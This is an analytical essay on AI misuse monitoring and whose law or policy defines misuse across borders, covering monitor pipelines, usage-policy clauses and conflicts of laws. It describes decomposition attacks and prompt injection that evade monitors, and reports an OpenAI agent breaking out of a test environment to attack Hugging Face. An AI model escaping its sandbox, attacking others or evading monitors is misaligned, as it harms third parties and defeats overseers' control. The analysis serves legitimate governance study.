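# Who defines misuse when AI systems monitor other AI systems across borders

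## How AI use is monitored and who can write the rules

AI companies watch how people use their models. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, serve users in many countries and use automated monitors to look for fraud, hacking, weapons work and other uses that their rules forbid. A monitor is usually an AI model itself. It reads what people ask another AI system to do, or what that system does, and flags, blocks or reports apparent violations. The company that runs the watched model and offers it to others is the provider, and its published rules are its usage policy.

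The user, the provider and the people affected by a use often live under different national laws, and states disagree about surveillance, weapons and speech. Routine police work in one country can be a crime in another. "Misuse" here means use of an AI system that some rule forbids, which leaves open whose rule counts. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) defined misuse as the intentional use of AI for harmful outcomes. They added that harm depends on values, which makes misuse a "contentious and political concept", and they kept to cases that large parts of society would call harmful. A monitor on live traffic cannot limit itself to those cases, because it has to either flag or allow everything people type.

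### From a prompt to a ban

The idea predates today's chatbots. A 2021 conference poster by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, proposed "misuse indicators", or patterns of use that warrant a closer look. Their example was a rented face-recognition service. A customer whose images contain a great many different faces over time may be running surveillance, although no single image would show it.

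Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by how much of the record it reads, how often it gives a verdict, and the function it uses to assign a suspicion score, which ranged from 1 to 10 in their tests. The company sets a threshold, and the first message whose score reaches it triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false matches, which are flags against a person or act that the rule does not cover. Because reviewers have limited time, Pramod and colleagues measure how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than one in ten harmless conversations.

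Companies build several more steps around that score. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* gives the clearest step-by-step account, covering OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. The first step uses classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories. Microsoft's classifiers check both the user's prompts and the model's outputs for set categories of harm and assign a severity level to each match. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Each one looks for a particular kind of violation, and several can run at once while the conversation continues. Detecting known images of child sexual abuse is simpler, because software only compares a digital fingerprint of the uploaded file with a database of fingerprints.

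The next step combines signals, because harm often becomes visible only across many messages. In one of Pramod and colleagues' test conversations, an agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and moves to send the stolen data out only at message 67. Users can also deliberately split a forbidden aim into requests that each look innocent, which is called a decomposition attack. Microsoft therefore scores a customer's whole pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether there are signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level problems.

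At Microsoft, a language model normally reviews a case first, and an authorised employee steps in when confidence in the automated verdict is too low. For services that customers deploy in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged conversation in context and consider the user's earlier behaviour, because automated systems can detect a signal but miss intent or nuance.

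Companies' responses to suspected misuse range from mild to severe. Anthropic can add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's answer, or stop the answer. Under its *Usage Policy*, it may also warn users, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts, though a block by a real-time filter does not in itself mean that a user broke the policy. Microsoft emails the customer and usually allows them to explain. OpenAI also notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, but it does not specify which country's police it notifies.

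All of these steps depend on a written list of what to look for. Pramod and colleagues start their mathematics from a set of all "harmful or disallowed intents", but they concede that nobody can know that set in advance, so any checkable list of rules is incomplete. Someone else has to decide what belongs in the set before their method can be used.

### Three places to watch from

In the arrangement described so far, a provider's monitor checks use of the provider's own model, and the provider holds the prompts, the answers and the account behind them. The provider doesn't have to be the model's developer (Microsoft did not build OpenAI's models), and someone else can judge what the monitor flags. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announces a scheme in which business customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's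 software searches those records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends its flags to the customer's own staff, so no Anthropic employee has to look. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a scheme in which the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity and can still act on those.

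Banks and law firms had good confidentiality reasons for wanting these designs. But the designs also shift part of the decision about misuse to the customer. If a scheme like Anthropic's covered surveillance, a police contractor's own staff would review the flags raised against the contractor.

Online services, such as shops and code repositories, run a second kind of monitor, which watches the AI agents that visit them. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the record so far, writes text or calls a tool such as a browser, and reads the result. The service has records of what the agent did on its site, but it does not know which provider the agent came from, let alone which account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-checking agent that overwhelms another company's servers. That company can see the traffic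 but cannot trace it to whoever sent it.

The same gap appeared in a serious incident in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. According to Chocron and colleagues, nobody could say whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

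A third party or a government could also monitor several companies' systems at once, which would give it wider coverage than any one company has. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that hostile users seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use different AI models at different stages of their work, so a single provider sees only part of what they do. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use and discusses an earlier proposal that cloud companies, which already host the models, could keep records, verify and enforce on a regulator's behalf. Fifteen of the twenty have some technical basis in commercial use today, but Ansari rates none as adequate when a highly capable state is running the model. This is a problem for cross-border monitoring, since a state may be the party whose conduct is in dispute.

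### Who acted, and where

When one person types to a plain chatbot and reads the answer, it is fairly clear who used the model. With an agent, it is harder to tell. The operator who built the agent holds the account but may not have intended any of what the agent did, because the instruction may have come from the operator's customer or from a stranger. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger hides a command in an email or web page, and the agent reads it and carries it out as if the user had given it.

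The provider's logs only partly help. In Chocron and colleagues' model, the provider records what crosses its interface and ties each call to an account, but it cannot see the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world. The affected party has evidence of those actions but not of the calls or the account behind them.

People cannot simply hold the agent responsible either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents are not legal entities and proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity layer for agents in China, acknowledges that individuals and small firms have a real interest in not revealing their legal identity to every platform their agents use. The *International AI Safety Report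 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. Anthropic's policy holds users responsible for whatever their agents do, including through browsers and connected systems.

It is also hard to determine where an agent acts. Its software can run on a rented server in one country, call a model in a second, log in to a website in a third and collect data about people in a fourth. Each of these countries might claim jurisdiction, the legal power to make rules for an act, to judge it or to enforce rules against it. The network address in the provider's log shows where a connection came from, which may not be where the user is.

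### The facts of a case and the rule for it

A reviewer with a flagged case has to establish what somebody did, and then whether a rule forbids it. The first step can be hard. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website, which may be innocent or part of an abuse depending on context. More evidence helps the reviewer tell which, such as a longer record, a pattern across accounts or an answer from the customer.

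It does much less to settle questions about rules. Two reviewers with the same complete log will disagree if one applies the law of a country that permits the act and the other applies the law of a country that forbids it. Neither has made a mistake, so a more accurate classifier would not resolve their disagreement.

Providers mostly deal with this by applying their own rules first. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, published under the European Union's Digital Services Act and covering most of 2024, describes how staff first test content against OpenAI's terms and policies. If the content passes and someone has alleged that it is illegal, they then test it against the applicable law. All the moderation OpenAI did on its own initiative in the EU in that period was based on its terms. For the following year, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* records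 no orders from member states under the Act's provision on reporting government orders.

Other bodies have a claim to write it, and some already do:

- The provider writes the usage policy. It can override local definitions outright: Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a child "regardless of jurisdiction" when it looks for sexual abuse of minors.
- The provider's home state can bind the company directly and may have foreign uses in mind. Anderljung and Hazell describe the American chip export controls of October 2022 as aimed at what the US government "considers Chinese misuses of AI capabilities".
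- The user's state comes in through the policy itself. Anthropic forbids users to break the laws "in your jurisdiction", so one sentence has a different content in each country.
- The state of the people affected has the victims, and often the evidence. It may have no practical hold on the user or the provider.
- The customer, a business or public body that buys access, may review flags or negotiate terms. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate.
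- An international body could supply a common text. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have said that the UN's principles on business and human rights inform their practice, according to Anderljung and Hazell, which is a good deal weaker than a rule a monitor could apply.

### The running case

The following case is invented but borrows from a request for a written proposal that OpenAI reported in 2025. A police contractor in country A, connecting through country B, asks an agent run by a provider in country C to write software that will compare travel bookings with a police watch-list and flag members of an ethnic minority. Country A's law permits this, but country B's law and the provider's policy forbid it.

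Anthropic's policy, for example, bars using its products to track people's movements without their consent, including for predictive policing, and separately bars building or improving tools for that purpose. Under a clause like the second, the contractor breaks the policy when the agent writes the code, even if the model never handles a booking.

The provider's monitor might still have trouble detecting this, because the work could arrive as separate requests to read a file of bookings, match names with variant spellings, and add a column for place of birth. Each is ordinary database programming, and a classifier that scores them one at a time may pass them all. A summary of the whole account has a better chance of revealing the purpose, especially if the contractor has mentioned the watch-list. An airline's monitor would find nothing, because the software runs on police machines after the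 agent has finished. If A's government ran a monitor over several providers, it could have the full record and still clear the request as lawful.

Suppose the reviewers establish all the facts about who the contractor is, what the software does and whom it picks out. The provider can ban the account under its policy. A would call the ban interference with legitimate policing. B would call the request unlawful, if its law covers someone who only connects through its territory. The case doesn't establish what C's law requires. The passengers include people from A and quite possibly foreigners, whose own states may also object.

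A conflict of laws arises when two states' laws apply to the same act and treat it differently. If B's law applies to the contractor, this case is a conflict, but a mild one, because A permits the software without requiring it and the provider can refuse without breaking either state's law. If A ordered the provider to help and B forbade it, the provider would break one state's law whatever it did.

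## Three ways to define misuse: by law, by permission and by a list of acts

The police contractor's request was lawful in country A, unlawful in country B and contrary to the provider's policy. These judgments are based on different kinds of rules. Usage policies contain three kinds, and a monitor needs different facts to apply each.

A legality rule counts a use as misuse if the applicable law forbids it. Applying this rule requires knowing what the user did, which state's law governs the act, what that law currently forbids, and any other facts that determine legality, such as whether the user holds a licence. The monitor has access to the requests and answers, and a network address gives some indication of where the user is, but the monitor cannot see a licence and the logs do not record which law applies.

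Under a permission rule, a use is misuse if whoever is entitled to permit it has not done so. That might be the owner of a computer system, a person in a photograph, or the provider itself. The monitor has to know who that is, whether they agreed, and what they agreed to. Usually it has only the user's word. Permission that only the provider can give is easier to verify, because the provider can check its own records.

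A list rule counts a use as misuse if it fits a description on a list, regardless of whether it is legal or who has permitted it. The monitor needs to know only what the act was, and the log records much of that. But some descriptions include a purpose or a client, which may not be in the log.

### Reading two policies clause by clause

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Both combine the three kinds of definition. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a general rule against illegal use is a ban on "illicit activities, goods, or services", which does not specify a country.

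| What the clause forbids | Kind of rule | What the log may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: breaking "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction" | Legality | Where the user is |
| Anthropic: illegally selling or transferring weapons | Legality | Whether the seller has a licence |
| Anthropic: looking for weaknesses in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner" | Permission | Whether the owner agreed |
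| OpenAI: building face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them | Permission | Whether they consented |
| Anthropic: sexualising anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction" | List | The age of a real person |
| Anthropic: finding content to censor for a government | List | Whether a government is behind the request |
| OpenAI: real-money gambling | List | Whether the stakes are real |

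Different companies can apply different kinds of rule to the same subject. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five providers as of November 2025. It contrasts Anthropic's fixed age with that of the Chinese company DeepSeek, "18 or the minimum age required in your country", which can depend on local law.

A single policy can also define misuse in more than one way. Anthropic forbids all weapons design but forbids selling weapons only when the sale is illegal. A licensed arms dealer could therefore get help with an invoice but not with a blueprint. Prostitution is harder to place. Anthropic lists it under the heading on illegal activity, but without the word "illegally" that qualifies the entry on drugs. A licensed brothel in Germany, where prostitution is legal, could use Claude to write its website if the heading limits the ban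 to illegal prostitution, but not if the entry covers all prostitution. A monitor would need to know which reading Anthropic intends.

Anthropic's documents also differ on whose law counts. The usage policy refers to the user's jurisdiction. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users guarantee that their inputs, and the actions they direct Claude to take, break no laws "applicable to those Inputs or Actions". That wording could include a foreign law if it applies to the act. It also makes users responsible for knowing the law, although the monitor still has to form a view of the law before it can flag anything.

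Under its usage policy, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the output for high-risk uses, such as medical advice or loan decisions, but tells users to follow local law if it conflicts with that requirement. The policy's universal prohibitions do not include this instruction, and the general text makes no exception for a user whose government orders a prohibited act. Anthropic can, however, negotiate separate terms with some government customers.

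### Three hard examples

A user asks an agent to probe a hospital's network for weaknesses and explains that the hospital has hired her to do it. If the hospital never agreed, the same request is an attack. The conversation can be identical word for word in both cases, so no classifier could tell them apart from the text alone. She could paste in a signed letter, but an attacker could forge one. Vetting security testers in advance, as Anthropic does in one of its programmes, helps to establish who she is but doesn't prove that this hospital agreed to the test. Even a genuine letter may come from the wrong party, for instance if the hospital rents its servers from a cloud company that never agreed. Anthropic also accepts an owner's authorisation only if the work complies with applicable law, so a reviewer who has confirmed the letter must still check whether the test is legal, possibly for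 a hospital abroad.

Since a provider can seldom confirm such facts, it matters how sure it has to be before it acts. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new wording of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic used to reserve penalties for cases where "we learn that you have violated" the policy, but since November it may act if "we suspect that you may have". A security tester with an unverifiable letter therefore loses real protection, although Anthropic has also added a warning to the possible responses, which softens the change a little.

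OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. These are permission rules, because each company can agree to exceptions and knows whom it has given permission. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their outputs to make training material for models meant as substitutes for its own. The ban covers scores and rankings as well as text, and it applies even to someone who never trains the resulting model. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without its authorisation. The restrictions are contractual, so they bind a user even in a country whose law freely allows such training, although a court there might decline to enforce them.

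The provider cannot see the customer's purpose. A customer who has a model grade ten thousand answers may be running a benchmark, which OpenAI allows, or preparing training data, which it prohibits. The ban also covers evaluation outputs that somebody later uses for training. In that case, the prohibited use happens after the monitor has processed all the data it will receive.

The last example is censorship that local law requires. Suppose a country orders social networks to delete posts that insult its head of state, and a network asks a model to find them. A rule based on local law would not count this as misuse. Anthropic's list forbids identifying content to censor "on behalf of a government organization", but it exempts content moderation that doesn't serve a forbidden purpose. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether a company that obeys a deletion law is acting on the government's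 behalf. If it is, the clause also covers a network that removes posts because German law requires it, since the clause doesn't distinguish between governments. A permission rule helps little, because the network's owner agrees, the people who wrote the posts don't, and the two sides dispute whose agreement counts. OpenAI's list doesn't name censorship. Its closest entry bans interfering with people's "exercise of human rights", and a reviewer would have to decide which deletions do that.

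### The argument that misuse means illegality

One way out of these difficulties is to drop the other two kinds of rule and let the law decide. The argument runs as follows:

1. People disagree about which uses are harmful, so a monitor should apply rules made by someone with the standing to make them.
2. Legislatures and courts have that standing, because they work in public and answer for what they do. Companies do not.
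3. If the law allows a use, a company has no business calling it misuse.
4. For any given use, a monitor can establish which law applies and what it requires.

Monitors should therefore flag illegal uses and nothing else.

In early 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to accept a version of the definition by law. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the department wanted to use the company's technology "for all lawful purposes" and that its spokesman refused to let any company dictate terms for operational decisions. Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* reports the military's view that an AI supplier should have no more say over how its product is used than the supplier of any other weapon or technology. A Pentagon official argued, according to Breaking Defense, that the government's existing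 safeguards should be enough. The department had only US law in mind, so the fourth premise posed little difficulty for it.

The second premise has the best support. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) is about building AI systems that obey the law, but most of its reasons for relying on law apply to monitors too. Democratic lawmaking is in principle open to the public, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Courts test rules in real disputes and make them more precise through precedent. Companies' safety documents, by contrast, have traditionally been short, with few worked examples. When a legislature amends a statute, anything tied to that statute changes too.

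However, Kolt and colleagues say law has this legitimacy "at least in democratic societies governed by the rule of law", a condition that excludes many states. Even a well-run democracy answers mainly to its own public, and the foreign passengers in the running case had no vote on country A's policing laws. The premise is strongest when the lawmaker, the user and everyone affected belong to the same country, but those cases are also the least disputed.

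The third premise equates what the law allows with what it has approved, though often the legislature has never considered the conduct in question. *Legal Alignment* describes law as covering only a small part of a community's values and recommends treating legal compliance as a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) likewise holds that respect for the rule of law "does not require executing every lawful request". A printer who turns down a lawful pamphlet does not claim to have outlawed it. Defenders of the premise can answer that a few companies supply the strongest models, so their refusals have more effect than a printer's. That concern about market power is fair, but it supports limits on refusals more than it supports a duty to serve every lawful purpose.

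Laws also lag behind AI. Legislators wrote most of them for human beings, who work slowly and whom the police catch only some of the time. Kolt and colleagues point out that an act can be harmless when a person does it and harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a statute may treat having agents look up the public posts of everyone in a city the same as looking up one stranger's. The law may catch up in time, but until then monitors still have to decide whether such acts are misuse.

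The fourth premise is hard to apply when laws conflict. Several states' laws may apply to a single use, and *Legal Alignment* treats it as unsettled who may choose among them. What counts as misuse depends on who chooses. If a use is misuse when any one of these laws forbids it, the strictest state sets the rule for everybody, but if all of them must forbid it, the most permissive state can license any use.

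Applying a law is also difficult once a monitor has found it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that an AI agent trained to satisfy the wording of a rule may find a technically lawful way to defeat its purpose. Users can do the same to get past a monitor that checks only the wording. Judging by the law's purpose avoids this problem, but then somebody has to say what the purpose is, which reopens the disagreement about values that the law was supposed to settle.

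The most serious objection to defining misuse as illegality is that some laws order abuses. Under that definition, a monitor has no ground to flag persecution that a statute authorises. Kolt and colleagues consider it clear that a well-designed AI system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They suggest international human rights law as a possible standard where domestic law falls short, but admit that systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. Their suggestion is sensible, but it means misuse can no longer be defined simply as breaking the law, because somebody must rank one body of law above another.

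The law can also forbid acts that few people would call misuse. A journalist who asks a chatbot to polish an article criticising her president may be committing a crime in her country. Read literally, Anthropic's clause on the laws "in your jurisdiction" makes that misuse, as would any policy that treats local law as the minimum. *Legal Alignment* accepts that breaking the law is sometimes morally desirable, as in civil disobedience. Across borders, then, illegality is neither necessary nor sufficient for misuse as most people would understand the word. None of this answers the complaint about standing, which applies directly to the provider's list.

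### The argument for the provider's list

One argument for defining misuse as the acts a provider has listed is that a monitor can check a log more easily against a description of an act than against a foreign statute or a stranger's consent. Another is that the list is the same for every user of a service, so nobody gains by connecting through a permissive country. The other arguments are that the provider can revise the list quickly and is entitled to set conditions on its own product.

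Some entries in a list of banned acts, such as "real money gambling", are clear, but "illicit activities" is not, and neither is a ban that depends on whether a government is behind a request. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers often had to guess how a provider would interpret its own terms, particularly in security, psychology and the social sciences.

Each company's list is uniform only within its own service, so a user barred by one list can often find another that allows the same use. All five providers in Davidson and colleagues' comparison prohibited illegal activity and incitement to violence, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had terms against developing weapons, or against uses for surveillance and policing. Licences for models that anyone can download show a similar pattern. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*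 (2026) compares five such licences, including those for Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma. All five restrict breaches of law, harm and deception, but only DeepSeek's also restricts military use.

Companies have the advantage of speed, since few legislatures could respond to new kinds of misuse within a year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new version draws on misuse the company had seen over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. But a company can also remove a rule quickly. Rijo reports that the November revision dropped a ban on targeting voters individually from their personal data. From 12 November, a campaign that did this no longer broke a specific rule, and no parliament had voted on the change. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning altogether. Its changelog shows fourteen entries since February 2021.

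That leaves the provider's right to choose, and OpenAI's own principles for national security partnerships contain an objection to it. They say that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should settle how governments use AI, and that "OpenAI is not elected". The same document names uses the company will not support, including mass domestic surveillance. The two positions are compatible if the list only states what OpenAI declines to sell, but they are harder to reconcile if the list is supposed to settle what counts as wrongdoing.

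OpenAI's ban on training rival models shows why the difference matters. OpenAI gives a safety reason for the ban: training on a model's outputs can transfer its abilities without its safeguards. The ban also shields OpenAI from competitors. The same policy covers weapons and child abuse, and a user who breaches any of these bans can lose their account. That is a reasonable consequence of breaking a supplier's terms, but a report to the police would need further grounds, because breaching a company's private terms isn't in itself a crime.

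### The running case under each rule

If misuse is defined by the law of the user's own jurisdiction, the contractor in country A does nothing wrong, because A's law permits the software. The monitor could easily get this wrong, because the network address in its log points to country B, where the work is forbidden. B's law might still count under wording like that of Anthropic's consumer terms, if it applies to the act.

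Under a permission rule, misuse depends on whether the passengers consented. A reviewer can fairly easily infer that they did not, since people on a police watch-list have rarely agreed to be there. The contractor could reply that passengers may have accepted ticket conditions that let the airline share their data with the authorities, and that Anthropic exempts tracking "that individuals have agreed to". Or it could argue that the police need nobody's consent, in which case the state would have the authority to give permission instead of the passenger. Either way, a reviewer has to decide who was entitled to give permission before asking whether they gave it.

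The lists give the firmest answer. Besides its clauses on tracking, Anthropic prohibits discriminatory practices based on ethnicity, regardless of local law. Its ban on using biometric data to sort people by race would not apply, because names and places of birth are not biometric. OpenAI forbids classifying people by personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes, and it requires its own approval for any police use. Once a reviewer knows what the software does, the contractor's location and the small print on the tickets no longer matter. Country A can still object that nobody in A helped write the lists.

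## Which country's law applies to a single use of AI

A monitor can test a request against the law only once somebody has settled which state's law governs it. International law seldom picks out one state. It accepts several grounds for claiming jurisdiction:

- Territory: a state may regulate what happens on its own soil, including an act that begins there and ends abroad, or the reverse.
- Effects: some states also claim acts done entirely abroad that cause serious harm at home. American and European competition authorities use this ground against foreign cartels.
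- Nationality: a state may bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act. More controversially, it may claim acts committed against its citizens abroad.
- Protection of the state: a state may punish foreigners abroad for attacks on its security or basic functions, such as forging its currency.
- Universal crimes: any state may try a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, whoever committed them and wherever.

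Several countries can claim jurisdiction over one AI request. Suppose a Brazilian living in Spain uses an American company's model, running on a server in Ireland, to write a program that steals from a bank in Japan. Spain can claim jurisdiction because he typed the request there, Ireland because the model ran there, Japan because the bank lost money there, and Brazil because he is a citizen. The United States can regulate the company. None of these claims cancels the others, and no general rule ranks them.

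States also disagree about how far each ground for jurisdiction extends. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring American licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and two other countries, to keep the chips from reaching China. China's foreign ministry called this "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But China also claims jurisdiction over acts abroad that have an "appropriate connection" with China, under its Decree 835 of April 2026, which Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026) translates in full. The decree uses the same phrase as one test of whether a foreign state has overreached, and Chinese officials apply it in both cases. When two states claim jurisdiction over the same act, the decree suggests treaties,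 diplomacy or consultation, none of which would help a reviewer decide what to do with a flagged request.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state's power to make rules extends further than its power to enforce them. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, over a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to acts abroad but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Japan can therefore make the bank robbery a crime under Japanese law, but its police cannot arrest the man in Spain without Spain's permission.

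A state's ability to enforce its law against a company depends on what it can reach, such as staff, a subsidiary, a bank account or a network connection it can cut. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, has run into this limit in its dispute with the American forum 4chan. A provider's home state is usually best able to enforce its law, because the provider's head office and most of its money are there.

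A provider could reasonably ask which laws apply to a request, or which of those laws anyone could enforce against the provider. The enforceable laws are fewer and matter more to the provider's lawyers. But a provider that considered only those laws would ignore the law of any state too small or too poor to punish it, however badly the use hurt people there.

### The EU AI Act outside the EU

The European Union's AI Act applies to some people and companies outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers "deployers" in the EU, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers and deployers outside the EU are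 covered when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If a recruiter in India uses an American company's model to rank candidates for an employer in Berlin, the Act can apply to both the recruiter and the American company.

The Act has large exceptions. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under police or judicial cooperation agreements with the EU, if their country adequately protects people's rights.

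The 2026 amendment kept this reach and added a ban relevant to monitors. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a provider can break this rule without intending its system for that purpose, if such output is reasonably foreseeable, users can reproduce it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An American provider with European customers therefore needs those safeguards whatever American law requires.

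The Act gives a monitor few rules to apply to most other kinds of misuse. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, written before the amendment, checked the Act against nine kinds of malicious use and found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. It found no direct coverage of four, including biological weapons and autonomous weapons. EU lawmakers had left much of the rest to existing criminal and sectoral law, which makes sense within Europe but assumes that other countries have similar laws. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as foreseeable use that departs from a system's intended purpose. But the provider specifies that purpose in its instructions and sales materials, so even under this far-reaching law, the company partly defines misuse.

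### Five acts and three states

A simple example makes it easier to compare ways of dealing with overlapping laws. Suppose an AI model can perform five acts, a to e. State A forbids a and b, state B forbids b and c, and state C forbids d. Local law therefore forbids five of the fifteen combinations of state and act and permits the other ten. The provider could instruct its monitor to apply the strictest law everywhere, block only what all three states forbid, apply the law of the user's own state, or apply the law of the provider's home state.

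| Rule | Users in A get | Users in B get | Users in C get | Locally lawful uses blocked | Locally forbidden uses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest law everywhere | e | e | e | 7 | 0 |
| Only what all three forbid | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | 0 | 5 |
| Local law | c, d, e | a, d, e | a, b, c, e | 0 | 0 |
| Home law, provider in C | a, b, c, e | a, b, c, e | a, b, c, e | 2 | 4 |

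Applying the strictest law lets the provider run one service without breaking any of the three laws. It also protects everyone the three laws were meant to protect. But users lose seven of their ten lawful uses, and those in C lose the most because C forbids the least. Each additional state the provider serves can add to the list of blocked acts but never shorten it. If one state bans jokes about its president, users in every state lose help with writing them.

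Blocking only what all three states forbid has the opposite effect. The monitor blocks nothing, not even b, which two of the states prohibit. Users gain, but anyone harmed by acts a to d loses, and the provider risks penalties in all three states. Adding states can only shorten the list of blocked acts, so this rule does some good only if every state shares some standards.

Local law looks best in the table because no user loses a lawful use and no one breaks the rules of the state they are in. But the provider has to run three services and work out where each user is, which is difficult. Dissidents in a repressive state also remain under that state's law.

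The two zeros depend on each act affecting people only in the user's own state. Suppose c is compiling a file on a private person's movements, and a user in A compiles one on a resident of B. The monitor allows it because A's law does, although B can claim jurisdiction because the act affects its resident. If every act affected people in all three states, and all three claimed jurisdiction for that reason, all three laws would govern every request, and only the strictest rule would comply with them all. The more willing states are to regulate foreign acts that have effects at home, the less room the monitor has to allow what only some of them permit.

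Home law is simple to apply, and it satisfies the state best able to punish the provider. But if the provider is in C, users in A and B lose d because of a law they had no part in making. They also gain access to acts their own states forbid, unless those states can fine the provider or block it. Since only a few countries host the leading AI companies, this rule would give those countries considerable power over users in other countries.

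Home law already has this effect in other services. *EU court ruling may limit reach of US sanctions* (Rubenfeld and Coyle, 2026) reports that after the United States sanctioned a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, she lost access to her credit cards, and Amazon's Alexa stopped responding to her.

### When one state requires what another forbids

In the cases so far, blocking an act has never broken a law. Now suppose B requires d while C still forbids it. The provider can sometimes comply with both laws by performing d for users in B and blocking it for users in C. That fails when both laws apply to the same request, for example because the user is in B and the provider is in C. Performing d then breaks C's law, and blocking it, as the strictest rule would, breaks B's.

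This matters for the design of monitors, because companies tend to treat refusal as the safe choice when the law is unclear. Refusal is no longer safe once a state requires the act in question or penalises refusals made for the wrong reason.

Some states create such conflicts deliberately through blocking statutes, which forbid people from complying with particular foreign laws. The EU has had one since 1996. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021) quotes its main provisions. EU companies and residents may not comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex, whether "actively or by deliberate omission". They can recover damages for losses those laws cause them, and EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments that give effect to the listed laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing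 would seriously damage its interests.

Bank Melli, owned by the Iranian state, had a branch in Germany that depended on Telekom Deutschland for phone and internet and had always paid on time. In November 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions that penalised even non-American companies for dealing with the bank outside the United States. Telekom's parent group made about half its turnover in the United States, so Telekom risked American penalties if it kept serving the bank, but EU law forbade it to comply with the sanctions. Within two weeks it cancelled all the bank's contracts. It did the same to at least four other companies with links to Iran.

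The court's summary, *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), sets out three holdings. The ban on complying applies even without an order from an American authority. A company may cancel a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying the sanctions, it must prove otherwise. A national court may annul the cancellation only if doing so would not cause the company disproportionate loss, and in weighing this, that court should consider whether the company asked the Commission for an exemption. The judges left the outcome to the German courts.

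The rule on proof matters for automated monitoring because a monitor often records which rule triggered a flag. Without such a record, a customer can seldom find out why a supplier dropped it, and Telekom gave no reasons for its second notice of cancellation. If an AI provider in the EU closed an account and its log cited an American law listed in the annex, the log could be the evidence that shifts the burden of proof to the provider.

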